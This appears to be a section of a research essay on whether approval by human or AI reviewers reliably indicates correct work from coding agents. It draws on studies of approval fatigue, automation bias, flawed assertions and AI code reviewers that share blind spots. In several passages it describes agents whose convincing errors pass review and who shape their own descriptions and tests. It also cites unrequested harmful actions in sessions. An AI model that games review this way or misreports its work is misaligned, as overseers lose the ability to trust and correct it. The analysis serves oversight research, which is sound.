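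In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier post, gave the figure as 93% and described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Yet users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, so they evidently don't approve everything out of habit. A plan is easier to read than a shell command, and it concerns what the user wants, which the user knows best. Some users probably reject a plan because they have changed their minds, not because the plan has an error. A pull request falls between the two. It is rarer and better explained than a command prompt, but its errors may be deep in the code.

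As they gain experience, some users stop checking each action beforehand and watch for trouble instead. Resilient Cyber's newsletter article *The Human in the Loop Illusion* discusses Anthropic's data on this. New users let Claude Code run without any approvals about 20% of the time, while those with 750 sessions do so over 40% of the time. But the experienced users also interrupt the agent more, in roughly 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

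The testers in the study worked in an artificial environment where none of their own files were at risk, so they had less reason to look. They judged single commands rather than code changes, which come with tests and usually allow more time. But the command was meant to be obviously dangerous, and a convincing error in a pull request would be harder to spot. The 13.6% could therefore be too low or too high for code review. Anthropic was also deciding whether to make its own classifier the default, and a poor result for human reviewers supported doing so. The company still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

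Anthropic's data from real sessions suggest the same conclusion. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those using the classifier. These figures are harder to interpret because users choose their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

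### When inspection costs more than it saves

The testers may have been sensible not to look, since a mistake would have done them little harm. The same could be true of a developer with a reliable agent and a long queue. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues that shallow review of a code change becomes rational when the harm from a missed defect feels remote, even for a person who intends to be careful.

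Let *d* be the chance that inspection detects an error if there is one, *H* the harm that the error would do, and *c* the cost of inspecting. Inspection is worthwhile only if

(1 − *p*) × *d* × *H* > *c*.

With *p* = 0.98, *d* = 0.6, *H* = $500 and *c* = $10, the expected gain from inspecting is 0.02 × 0.6 × $500 = $6, which is $4 less than the cost. If an error would do $2,000 of harm, the expected gain is $24 and inspecting is worthwhile. The break-even point is about $833 of harm. By this standard, a developer can reasonably skip reviewing a throwaway script but should carefully review code that handles customers' orders.

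Inspection can be worth its cost overall but not to the reviewer. If the reviewer bears only a tenth of the $2,000 harm, inspection is worth $2.40 to the reviewer and $24 overall. An employer could make up the difference with a bonus for each error caught, but that gets expensive as the AI improves. The bonus has to be at least $833 to cover the reviewer's costs at *p* = 0.98, and $8,333 at *p* = 0.998. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research on this problem by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School. According to *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026), they showed that the payments needed to stop a rational reviewer from relying on the AI grow in inverse proportion to its error rate.

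Reviewers can usually choose a partial inspection, however. Suppose a quick look costs $1 and catches 20% of errors. With *p* = 0.98 and $500 of harm per error, it prevents an average of $2 in harm, so it is worth doing even though a full inspection is not. Some evidence suggests that brief checks can be this useful, though it comes from an AI reviewer. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a model that checked AI-written briefs caught 32% of the defective drafts with one lookup, 48% with three and all of them with nine. A reviewer who weighs costs and benefits this way will skim, and skimming mostly catches plain errors. So even a rational reviewer who knows the true value of *p* can produce an acceptance signal that rewards convincing errors.

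### Unnoticed errors look like successes

Real reviewers don't know *p*, and their experience gives them a biased estimate of it. A developer who thinks "I have approved a hundred of these and only three were bad" is counting every unnoticed error as a success.

Suppose that 5% of an agent's proposals are wrong, that inspection catches 60% of errors, and that each error does $500 of harm. Inspecting a proposal is then worth 0.05 × 0.6 × $500 = $15, more than the $10 it costs. The table shows what the reviewer would conclude after 100 proposals, assuming missed errors don't come to light by themselves.

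| Share inspected | Errors noticed | Estimate of *p* | Apparent value of inspecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3 | 97% | $9.00 |
| Half | 1.5 | 98.5% | $4.50 |
| One in ten | 0.3 | 99.7% | $0.90 |
| None | 0 | 100% | $0.00 |

Even the reviewer who inspects every proposal wrongly concludes that inspection isn't worth $10. Inspecting less then makes the agent seem more reliable, which appears to justify inspecting even less. A careful reviewer can stop this cycle by estimating *p* only from the proposals they inspected. But this estimate is still 97%, and correcting it to 95% requires knowing that inspection misses two in five errors. Reviewers can't learn this miss rate from their own reviews, but it could be measured by planting errors.

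*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) treats the same gap as a central difficulty in choosing which AI decisions to check, because feedback on a decision arrives only when someone audits it. Errors that surface later improve the estimate only if the reviewer hears about them and connects them to the right proposal.

People do seem to need such feedback. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had participants discuss questions about science, logic and probability with an AI assistant that argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the always-right assistant 67% of the time and the always-wrong one 21%. Without that feedback, they followed the always-wrong assistant 48% of the time and the always-right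 one 38%, so they had not learned from experience which one to trust. The questions were hard. Students in a preliminary test got only 47% right when choosing between two answers. Developers can often run the code, which should make them better judges than these participants, at least of errors that show up when it runs.

When errors become more convincing, reviewers underestimate the error rate further and have less incentive to inspect. Suppose that training leaves the agent's error rate at 5% but makes its errors harder to see, so that inspection catches 20% of them instead of 60%. A reviewer who inspects everything now finds one error per 100 proposals instead of three, and concludes that the agent has improved. The true value of inspecting a proposal has also fallen from $15 to $5, so even a reviewer who knew the real error rate would now save money by skipping the inspection, unless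 a better inspection method were available.

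## Errors that inspection misses

Reviewers who read proposals properly still approve some wrong ones. For premise 2 to hold, some errors must be consistently harder to see than others. Long before coding agents existed, psychologists studied related failures in people who worked with automated equipment or searched images for rare objects.

### Automation bias, complacency and rare errors

*Automation bias* means trusting a machine's output more than the evidence warrants, even while inspecting it. It can lead to a *commission error*, which is acting on a wrong output, or an *omission error*, which is failing to notice a problem because the machine did not flag it. A developer who approves the nightly import's do-nothing handler makes a commission error. A developer who checks every line the agent changed, but misses the same bug in a second program that the agent did not change, makes an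 omission error.

In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka measured how often people miss events that an automated aid fails to announce and how often they follow its wrong directions. Eighty students in a simple flight simulator had to follow a moving target and respond to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses, but it failed to announce six events and gave six wrong directions. The students knew that the aid was fallible and that the gauges were always accurate. Those without the aid missed an average of 0.18 of the six unannounced events, while those with it missed 2.44. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong directions, although the correct information was on the same screen.

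These students estimated that the aid's directions were right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. People can therefore underrate a machine and still follow it when it is wrong. Students who thought the aid was wrong more often tended to follow fewer of its wrong directions, but they may have thought so because they had noticed more of its mistakes.

*Complacency* means monitoring an automated system too little. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reports that it occurs when people have several tasks at once and their manual work competes with the automated task for attention. A developer who reviews agents' pull requests between spells of writing code is in that position. Complacency can lead to rubber-stamping, but automation bias can affect even a reviewer who has looked at all the evidence.

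People also tend to miss things that they rarely find. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which participants searched images for a target. When the share of images containing it fell from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose from 7% to 30%. Trained radiologists and airport screeners are susceptible too, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. If the same rates applied to code review, an agent that cut its errors fiftyfold, from 500 per 1,000 proposals to 10, would reduce the number that reviewers miss only about twelvefold, from 35 to 3.

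The causes of this effect are still in dispute. Fleck (2007) found that people often knew the target was there but had responded too quickly, and could catch the mistake if they were allowed to correct their last answer. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested 60 people and attributed the misses mainly to drifting attention. On either account, a reviewer misses whatever errors happen to appear while they are rushing or distracted. Rarity would then raise *f* without clearly making convincing errors more likely to be missed than plain ones, so it does little to support premise 2, which needs evidence about particular errors.

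### Judging AI-written assertions

The most detailed evidence comes from *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026). An *assertion* is a line of code that stops the program if a stated condition is false. Developers can use one to check that a function's result meets its requirements. Some researchers have proposed that people review AI-written assertions instead of the code itself, because assertions are shorter. This works only if people can tell correct assertions from incorrect ones.

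The experiment used 26 short Python functions, each with one correct and one incorrect assertion that GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 had written. The 86 programmers, two thirds of them professionals, each judged ten assertions and rated their confidence from 0 to 5. An assertion counted as incorrect if it would reject any result that met the function's requirements.

Participants approved 73.9% of the correct assertions and 51.0% of the incorrect ones. Their average confidence was about 4 for both kinds of assertion, and it was no higher when they judged correctly than when they judged incorrectly. With *t* = 0.74 and *f* = 0.51, approval multiplies the odds that a proposal is correct by only 1.45, compared with three for the reviewer in the earlier example. If 70% of all proposals were correct, about 77% of the approved ones would be.

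The widest gap came from a function that takes two lists and returns the elements they share, in order and without duplicates. This is the incorrect assertion, with the variables renamed:

```python
assert result == sorted([x for x in first
                         if x in second and result.count(x) == 1])
```

The right-hand side goes through the first list, keeps each element that also appears in the second list and occurs exactly once in the result, and sorts what is left. It counts copies only in the result, so duplicates in the first list can remain, although the conditions seem to cover all the requirements. If the lists are `[1, 1, 2]` and `[1, 4]`, the function correctly returns `[1]`, but the assertion keeps both 1s from the first list, compares `[1]` with `[1, 1]`, and stops the program.

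A quick trial would probably not reveal this. The function's documentation gives two examples, and neither has a repeated element in its first list, so the wrong assertion passes both. Of the participants who saw the correct assertion, 92% approved it, and of those who saw the incorrect one, 90% did. The incorrect assertion is therefore a convincing error by the earlier definition, but each percentage rests on only about a dozen answers, and this function was the most extreme of the 26.

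Many of the assertions came with an AI-written comment explaining them in plain English. Before the experiment, Kaufman and colleagues publicly registered a prediction that comments would help. The comments did not improve accuracy overall, even when they described the assertion exactly. Participants did spend about 20 seconds longer on an assertion with an exact comment than on one with no comment.

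Some comments were incomplete, leaving out one of the conditions that the assertion checked. Participants who read these were right 54.3% of the time, compared with 62.7% for those who had no comment. That difference could be due to chance, but accuracy was significantly lower than with exact comments. Confidence was higher with an incomplete comment (4.25) than with none (3.99). The agent's description of the nightly import is similarly incomplete, because "handling malformed records gracefully" leaves out that the import discards those records.

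Kaufman and colleagues had not registered a prediction about the gap between correct and incorrect assertions, and noticed it only in their early analysis, but it is so large that it is unlikely to be a fluke. The differences between the study and real code review are a better reason for caution. Participants answered an online questionnaire about isolated functions, whereas a developer can run the code and ask questions. The models that wrote the assertions are also several generations old, and current ones may make different mistakes. On the other hand, half of the assertions in the study were wrong, while a developer with a good agent meets errors much less often, which could make them harder to catch.

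### Complexity, labels and seniority

Complex code can also make reviewers more likely to accept an incorrect proposal. In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions*, Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) asked 385 developers to review a code change and decide whether to accept a suggested revision, like those GitHub users can accept with one click. The researchers varied the complexity of the code and whether a label credited the revision to a person or an AI, and they controlled whether the revision was correct. Participants accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was complex. The study did not find good evidence that the label had an effect or that it changed the effect of complexity.

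Complexity mattered less in the assertion experiment. The incorrect assertions were slightly more complex than the correct ones, but this did not explain why people judged them so inaccurately. The two results are compatible because Singh and colleagues deliberately compared simple code with complex code, while the assertions were all short and differed little in complexity.

In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) had 447 Microsoft engineers review the same four pieces of code. For each piece, the page randomly named the author as a junior or a very senior engineer, and the accompanying message stated whether the author had used AI. Disclosing AI use made no detectable difference to any rating, but engineers rated the same code as lower in quality, less readable and less secure when the page named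 a junior engineer as the author.

An earlier study at a Chinese technology company found that reviewers rated engineers who used AI as 9% less competent, but this penalty came only from reviewers who had not adopted AI themselves. Nearly all the Microsoft engineers (97.8%) used AI to write code, which may be why the penalty did not appear. The label also described a person using AI as a tool, so reviewers might react differently to code from an autonomous agent.

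Three of the four pieces of code contained planted bugs, but the study reports ratings and the number of comments, so it cannot show whether either label affected how many bugs people found. Neither label changed the number of comments. Some participants left no comments on code with planted bugs, and partway through the study the researchers began to require at least one. The seniority result suggests that reviewers might rate an agent's change slightly higher if a senior engineer submits it, although higher ratings would not necessarily lead to more approvals.

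A false claim about who wrote a security patch changed some reviewers' choices in one experiment. Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026), in *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, showed 111 master's students and 14 professionals four real vulnerabilities. Each came with two patches that passed the relevant tests, one written by GPT-4o and the other by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. After participants chose the patch they thought better, the researchers told them, falsely, that a person had written one of the two, and let them choose again. Most ignored the information, but some switched to the supposedly human patch, and a few said they did so because of its author.

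Participants preferred patches that made it clear how they fixed the vulnerability, kept the original functionality and looked easy to apply. They also cared about correctness. But they chose between two patches that had already passed the tests, so the experiment measured preference, not the ability to reject a bad fix. Their preferences are still relevant to an acceptance signal, because a patch can be clear and easy to apply but leave the vulnerability open.

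### Why distrust does not guarantee detection

Developers say they hold AI-written changes to a higher standard. In the survey of 239 practitioners by Rahman and colleagues, 64.9% said they initially had less trust in the correctness of AI-authored pull requests than of human-authored ones. If they could not verify part of a change in the time available, 43.9% would typically block an AI-authored change, and 19.4% would block a human-authored one. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman and colleagues found that reviewers were less willing to accept AI-generated revisions without further explanation, even after all automated checks had passed. Willingness fell for all eight types of change studied, and fell most for refactoring, which reorganises code without changing what it does.

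These answers are hard to reconcile with people approving half of the wrong assertions they see. They also contrast with a survey of 116 developers in Bangladesh reported in *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (Latif, Raihan and colleagues, 2026). In that survey, 99.1% said they had accepted AI-generated code that later turned out to have a subtle bug. The figure is not an error rate, since it includes developers who accepted only one such bug in their career. But it shows that any wariness these developers had did not keep out every such bug.

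The way the survey asked its questions may explain part of the difference. Respondents answered each question about human-authored changes and then the same question about AI-authored ones on the same page, which encourages them to contrast the two. When asked about their usual practice, they may also have described the standard they aim for instead. They had in mind whole pull requests from familiar projects, while the experiments used short pieces of unfamiliar code.

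Sincere distrust can also fail, depending on how the reviewer acts on it. Asking for more explanation may not help, since even exact explanations did not help people judge assertions. Checking the code directly looks more promising. When an AI had written the code, practitioners in the survey gave higher priority to inspecting the tests and running the code themselves, and more of them chose to rewrite part of the logic as a check. Latif and colleagues found that developers who reported reading code carefully also reported accepting fewer bugs.

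People can also miss errors when they intend to check. In a second flight-simulator experiment, with 144 students, Skitka told some participants that they must verify every direction from the aid, and for half of them the word "Verify" appeared beside each one. Neither measure significantly reduced the number of wrong directions they followed, and working in pairs didn't either. Only an explanation of commission and omission errors helped, and students who received it still followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong directions, compared with 3.84 after the standard training.

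Distrust also leads reviewers to reject good work. Take the 2,000 proposals from the earlier example, of which 1,400 are correct, and a reviewer as accurate as the programmers who judged the assertions. This reviewer approves 1,036 correct proposals and 306 wrong ones. Suppose the reviewer becomes more suspicious and rejects a quarter of what they would have approved, without getting better at spotting errors. They then approve 777 correct proposals and about 230 wrong ones. The extra suspicion has blocked about 76 wrong proposals and 259 correct ones, and the approved work is still only 77% correct. An acceptance signal from this reviewer would favour correct work by the same ratio as before.

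Rejecting only the proposals they felt least sure about would help reviewers if they felt less sure about the wrong ones. But the programmers who approved incorrect assertions were as confident as those who approved correct ones.

People sometimes reject good work. Participants in the assertion experiment rejected 26% of the correct assertions, and a false label led some people in the security experiment to abandon the patch they had judged better. Ignoring the machine can be worse than trusting it too much. In the first flight-simulator experiment, students with the aid responded correctly to an average of 88.7 of the 100 events, despite the aid's mistakes, while those without it averaged 83.7.

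### Which errors get through

Premise 2 requires that the same errors get past different reviewers. Kaufman and colleagues published separate figures for five of their functions, and the table restates those figures as approval rates.

| Function | Correct assertion approved (*t*) | Incorrect assertion approved (*f*) |
|---|---|---|
| `common` (shared elements of two lists) | 92% | 90% |
| `has_close_elements` | 77% | 82% |
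| `match_parens` | 18% | 18% |
| `choose_num` | 61% | 40% |
| `any_int` | 82% | 25% |

People approved nearly everything for the first two functions and rejected nearly everything for `match_parens`, whether it was right or wrong. They clearly told right from wrong only for `any_int`. These functions are not a typical sample, because the researchers picked them for having the largest and smallest differences between accuracy on correct and incorrect assertions. Even so, the approval rates for incorrect assertions vary more than chance would easily produce. If every incorrect assertion had the same 51% chance of approval and received about 14 answers, only about one of the full set of 26 should land more than 27 percentage points from 51%, but three of these five are more than 30 points away.

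In a follow-up study, ten developers talked through their reasoning on these five functions. Many compared the assertion with the documentation one requirement at a time, which may explain the difference. This method worked well for `any_int`, where the incorrect assertion left out a requirement, and one developer saw at once that nothing checked whether the inputs were integers. It works badly for the shared-elements assertion, which has a part that matches each requirement and is wrong only in how it combines them.

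Working through a specific case would expose that kind of error, but the developers mostly did this when they were already suspicious. They used a failing example against an assertion they thought was wrong 18 times, and 14 of those were to confirm an earlier impression. They may therefore never run the test that would reveal an error they don't suspect. The timings from the main experiment fit this explanation. Participants who caught an incorrect assertion spent an average of 123 seconds on it, and those who approved one spent 97. Since suspicion itself leads people to spend longer, the figures do not show that making everyone spend another 26 seconds would catch more errors.

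Comparing a proposal with its requirements also fails when nobody wrote down the important requirement. The request to fix the nightly import did not include keeping the damaged orders or warning anyone about them, so a reviewer who checks the change against the request finds nothing missing.

Reviewers are thus more likely to approve a wrong proposal if it appears to satisfy each stated requirement and works on the obvious examples. They are also more likely to approve it if the surrounding code is complex, and perhaps if the description is incomplete. The evidence for complexity is the strongest, because it comes from a large experiment that varied complexity directly. The evidence for incomplete descriptions is one comparison among several. The account of how developers compare requirements comes from only ten people, but it agrees with earlier research that Agarwal and colleagues cite,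 in which people judged code by whether it was readable, looked plausible or passed its tests. An AI label seems to be of little use in predicting which errors reviewers will approve.

In the assertion experiment, neither years of programming nor familiarity with Python, assertions or AI tools predicted how accurately the programmers judged. If that is also true of code review, senior and junior reviewers may well miss the same errors, and training on their pooled acceptance decisions would consistently reward those errors. A coding agent also has some control over the features that help an error pass review, because it writes its own description, often writes the tests, and can choose a complicated solution over a simple one.

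## AI models as reviewers

If human reviewers keep missing the same errors, a company could have an AI model review the work instead, or give its human reviewers a model's comments. A model doesn't get bored after fifty prompts. Anthropic's classifier blocked most of the dangerous commands that its human testers approved, but those commands were meant to be obviously dangerous. For approval to reliably indicate correctness, a model would also have to reject incorrect work that looks good.

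### From critics to code reviewers

The simplest AI reviewer reads a *diff*, the list of lines that a change adds and removes, and comments on it. OpenAI's CriticGPT, from 2024, was an early model for criticising AI-written code. According to *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), such critics caught more bugs than people working alone, and their critiques beat human ones in 63% of comparisons on code with naturally occurring errors. The critics also reported bugs that did not exist, but a person and a model working together did this less than the model alone.

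A diff shows only what a patch changes, so a reviewer reading it can miss what the patch leaves out. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, had six models review patches from stronger coding agents. Of the 101 faulty patches in their main set, 76 left out something the task required. In a smaller sample with nine such patches, the smallest model approved all nine when it saw only the diff.

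Newer reviewers can read the whole project and run its code. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes one that OpenAI trained as part of its Codex coding models. In the paper's tests, GPT-5 caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms when it could do both, and training for code review improved the results further. By October 2025 the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside the company.

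OpenAI trained it to favour *precision*, the share of reported problems that are real, at some cost to *recall*, the share of real problems that it reports. The reason is that developers ignore a tool that keeps raising false alarms. By the team's formula, a comment is worth making if

*qS* − *V* − (1 − *q*)*A* > 0,

where *q* is the chance that the problem is real, *S* the saving if it is, *V* the cost of checking and *A* the harm from a false alarm. If *S* is $100, *V* is $10 and *A* is $20, the reviewer should comment only when *q* is above one quarter. Cursor's Tab model had a similar incentive to stay silent. This is a sensible way to advise a developer, but it becomes risky if the team treats a review with no comments as approval, because the reviewer may have left out a bug that was 20% likely. Trębacz and colleagues warn against relying on a clean review in this way.

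Developers change their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments, and over 80% of their reactions to comments are positive. Both numbers measure how developers respond to the comments, so a bug that the reviewer doesn't mention lowers neither. The team's recall test uses bugs that an earlier reviewer found and people confirmed, so it excludes any bug that the earlier reviewer missed. The team also says that fewer merged pull requests now need later bug fixes, which would be better evidence, but it gives no figures.

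A person who starts from an AI review may also miss what the model missed. In the experiment in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), reviewers kept 89% of the issues ChatGPT Plus had reported and concentrated on the parts of the code it had pointed to. The students in the flight simulator made similar omission errors. Fully automated review does not guarantee better code either. In Imbue's *How AI code review can make correct code worse* (2026), one agent wrote code, another reviewed it and a third made the requested changes, but the average score did not change significantly.

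### Ninety patches that passed the tests

In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) measured both approval rates for current models, using patches for problems in the SWE-Bench Verified benchmark. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* explains that a patch solves a problem if it makes certain failing tests pass without breaking others. Shen and colleagues call a patch *plausible but wrong* if it passes those tests but fails the harder ones from *SWE-ABS*. The harder tests rejected 19.78% of 11,041 passing patches by 30 leading agents.

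The experiment used 90 agent-written patches for Django, a Python web framework. According to the researchers' corrected labels, 55 were wrong and 35 were correct. Three of Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models (Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, from strongest to weakest) reviewed every patch at low, medium and high effort. The effort setting controls how much work the model does before it answers.

The reviewer worked in a sealed environment with the original issue and a copy of the project that included the patch. It could read files, run commands and write its own tests, but it had no access to the benchmark's tests, the official fix or the internet. It was instructed to fail a patch only for an unmet requirement or a significant functional defect, not for poor style. It returned a pass or a fail, with comments.

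| Reviewer and effort | Wrong patches approved (of 55) | Correct patches rejected (of 35) | Average cost per review | Approved patches that are correct, if one in six submissions is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus, low | 37 (67%) | 2 (6%) | 4.4¢ | 88% |
| Opus, medium | 26 (47%) | 2 (6%) | 9.5¢ | 91% |
| Opus, high | 25 (45%) | 2 (6%) | 12.0¢ | 91% |
| Sonnet, low | 36 (65%) | 2 (6%) | 2.3¢ | 88% |
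| Sonnet, medium | 33 (60%) | 3 (9%) | 2.7¢ | 88% |
| Sonnet, high | 27 (49%) | 3 (9%) | 4.7¢ | 90% |
| Haiku, low | 43 (78%) | 2 (6%) | 0.2¢ | 86% |
| Haiku, medium | 35 (64%) | 7 (20%) | 0.4¢ | 86% |
| Haiku, high | 28 (51%) | 4 (11%) | 0.8¢ | 90% |

The last column uses the earlier formula with *p* = 5/6, because about one in six passing Django patches fails the harder tests. Out of 600 such submissions, Opus at high effort would approve about 471 of the 500 correct ones and 45 of the 100 wrong ones. About 91% of the approved patches would then be correct, compared with 83% without review. Its review multiplies the odds that an approved patch is correct by about 2.1. The programmers who judged assertions multiplied the odds by 1.45, but on a different task, and no humans reviewed these 90 patches.

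More effort helped every model. The researchers had registered an analysis in advance only for Opus, which at high effort caught 13 wrong patches that it approved at low effort, and missed one that it caught at low effort. Most of the improvement came between low and medium effort. In 18 of its 90 low-effort reviews, Opus gave a verdict without reasoning first. It approved all 18 patches, six of which were wrong.

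In many of the other mistaken approvals, the reviewing model's comments described the defect that made the patch wrong. Shen and colleagues, who used AI models to classify the comments, found this in 111 of the 290 approvals of wrong patches. A person who read those comments could have acted on them, but an acceptance signal that records only the verdict would count each patch as a success.

The reviewers in this experiment never saw the proposer's description of its patch, which a pull request normally includes. Shen and colleagues plan a separate study of how a note from the patch's author affects the verdict.

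### Whether the harder tests are fair

The reviewer may have been right to approve some of the "wrong" patches. One task in *SWE-ABS* was to make Django pass a password to the PostgreSQL database program through an environment variable (a named value that one program hands to another). Environment variables must be text, and the official fix converts the password to text first. Twenty-five agent patches did not, but they passed the original test, which tried only the password `secret`. They fail the harder test, which uses a password that isn't text, such as a whole number. A maintainer might consider this a real bug, or might say that the task didn't require support for such passwords.

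Other omissions are harder to excuse. Guo and colleagues describe an agent that had to make a Django search option reject any value other than true or false. It checked whether the value was `not in (True, False)`, which looks right, and even added its own test. But Python treats 1 as equal to `True`, so the option still accepts 1.

Shen and colleagues had Opus 5.5 judge whether each issue required the behaviour that the failing test checked. It judged that the issue did for only 6 of the 55 wrong patches and did not for 32. Another 14 were unclear, and 3 had no failing test because the researchers had found the error by reading the code. With the 32 excluded, Opus at high effort approved 8 of the remaining 23 wrong patches (35%), and the evidence that high effort beats low is no longer conclusive for any model.

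However, treating the 32 patches as correct does not improve the reviewer's results much. Opus at high effort rejected 15 of them, so it would have rejected 17 of 67 correct patches, about a quarter. Its ratio of true to false approvals would still be about 2.1. The classification is also uncertain, because no person checked it and the model that made it was one of the reviewers under test.

Overly strict tests are a known problem with these benchmarks. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), the SWE-ABS researchers revised or removed faulty tests for 53 problems before their main evaluation. Shen and colleagues still changed the labels on eight of their patches from wrong to correct, seven because the test checked an unstated detail of the official fix and one because the test was broken. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that engineers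 audited 138 problems that o3 did not solve consistently and found that 35.5% had tests that would reject many working solutions. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, are broken, some because the tests are too strict and others because they are too weak.

### Shared blind spots

A second reviewer helps only if it catches errors that the first one misses. If two reviewers each miss 40% of errors, 16% get past both when their misses are independent, and 40% when they miss the same errors. The same problem can arise between a proposer and its reviewer when both are built on the same model. If that model hasn't learned a rule, the proposer may break it and the reviewer will probably miss the violation. The false approval rate would then be highest for the errors this proposer tends to make, and training against that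 reviewer would not reward the proposer for learning the rule.

The Claude models approved many of the same wrong patches. Opus at medium effort approved 26 of the 55 wrong patches, and Haiku at high effort approved 28. Both approved 21 of the same patches, compared with about 13 expected if their verdicts had been independent. Overly strict tests may explain part of this overlap, since both models could have been right to approve some of those patches. Opus also reviewed 20 of the patches a second time at high effort, and none of its verdicts changed.

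Opus also remembered many of the official fixes from its training data. It approved wrong patches more often when it could reproduce the whole fix than when it could reproduce only part of it (64% versus 27% at medium effort). It may have been approving patches that resembled the fix it remembered, although the issues whose fixes it could fully reproduce may also have been harder to review.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, and its code reviewer use the same underlying model. Trębacz and colleagues monitor for shared blind spots by comparing the reviewer's comments on code by Codex and by people. A change followed 46% of its comments on pull requests written entirely by Codex and 53% of those on human-written ones. They conclude that the reviewer is about as effective on Codex's work as on people's. But this comparison can't detect an error that both the agent and the reviewer miss, because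 the reviewer leaves no comment on it.

Using a model from another company should reduce the overlap. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested this with 150 errors planted in 30 outputs from Claude Opus 4.6, which were code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Two reviews by Claude found 42.7% of the errors, while one by Claude and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair, however, so the gain may have come from using a stronger reviewer. The experiment also can't show whether Claude overlooks its own mistakes, because the errors were planted.

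Different models may share blind spots too. Song cites a study by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 models. On one set of benchmarks, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, and larger, more accurate models made more similar errors.

To see which errors models miss, Zietsman (2026) planted one bug in each of several short Python functions and asked for five reviews of each. Claude always caught textbook mistakes, such as a loop that stopped one step too early. It did less well when the code broke a professional convention. One function used a straight line to estimate interest rates between two dates, where bond traders use a logarithmic formula. In all five reviews, Claude raised an unrelated concern about sorting and declared the function correct.

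The last of these experiments used reviewers from several companies. The table shows how many of the five reviews caught each bug.

| Rule that the code broke | Claude | Codex | Gemini | Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft fuel reserves | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Start of the "gas day" in energy trading | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Order of medical diagnosis codes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Check digit in ship identification numbers | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
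| Electricity billing | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Detection ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on how much the code revealed and on the model's prior knowledge. The fuel function swapped the required reserves, which are 30 minutes for jets and 45 minutes for piston aircraft. All five of Claude's reviews stated the swapped figures as the official rule. In the gas day function, an unused import hinted at the bug. After Zietsman removed the import, Amazon Q's score fell from five to two.

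These experiments are small, and Zietsman chose the bugs to test this idea, so the percentages don't estimate how often AI reviewers miss errors in ordinary work. Amazon Q also runs on an Anthropic model, which makes the panel less varied than it looks. But the medical example shows that adding reviewers doesn't help when they all lack knowledge of the rule. A hospital billing clerk might have spotted the error immediately, even without being able to write the function.

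### What a written specification adds

Zietsman discovered by accident that a specification helps an AI reviewer. In the first version of the experiment on professional conventions, each function's documentation stated the convention, so Claude could find the bug by comparing the code with the documentation. Zietsman had to replace the documentation with neutral descriptions to test what Claude could find without that help.

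A specification can also be executable, meaning that it describes a starting situation, an action and the required result in a form that a computer can run as a test. For the nightly import, the test might start with a file containing one damaged order, run the import, and check that the program saved the other orders and reported the damaged one. The agent's do-nothing handler would fail this test even if no reviewer noticed the problem. Executable specifications caught every bug in Zietsman's experiments, but Zietsman wrote them knowing where the bugs were. A real team would have to think of the damaged order in advance.

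AI reviewers are less reliable when they have only written requirements to check against. The reviewers in Shen and colleagues' experiment had the full issue text and still approved at least 45% of the wrong patches. Song's reviewers were about as accurate without the original request as with it.

The experiments by Guo and colleagues suggest that reviewers need evidence from a check that someone has run. When GPT-4.1 received organised but unverified notes about what a patch might be missing, it caught 69% of the faulty patches but also rejected 62% of the good ones. When it received the results of the official tests, it judged all 122 patches correctly. Those tests also defined which patches were correct, so this shows only that the model can use a decisive result when it has one.

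Developers reviewing a new change have no such official tests, so Guo and colleagues also had a model write tests from the issue and the patch. They kept a test only if it failed on the original code, which showed that it detected the missing behaviour. Patches that still failed the test were wrong 82% of the time. Those that passed were correct only 30% of the time, barely above the 26% rate for all patches in the sample. Reviewers therefore have good reason to reject a patch that fails such a test, but little reason to approve one because it passes a single test.

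## Why a higher approval rate need not mean fewer errors

People and AI models both miss some kinds of error far more often than others, which supports premise 2. This evidence does not yet support premise 3, that optimisation finds those errors. Training on approval might just make the proposer better, and the approval rate would rise in either case.

### Two ways to reach 81%

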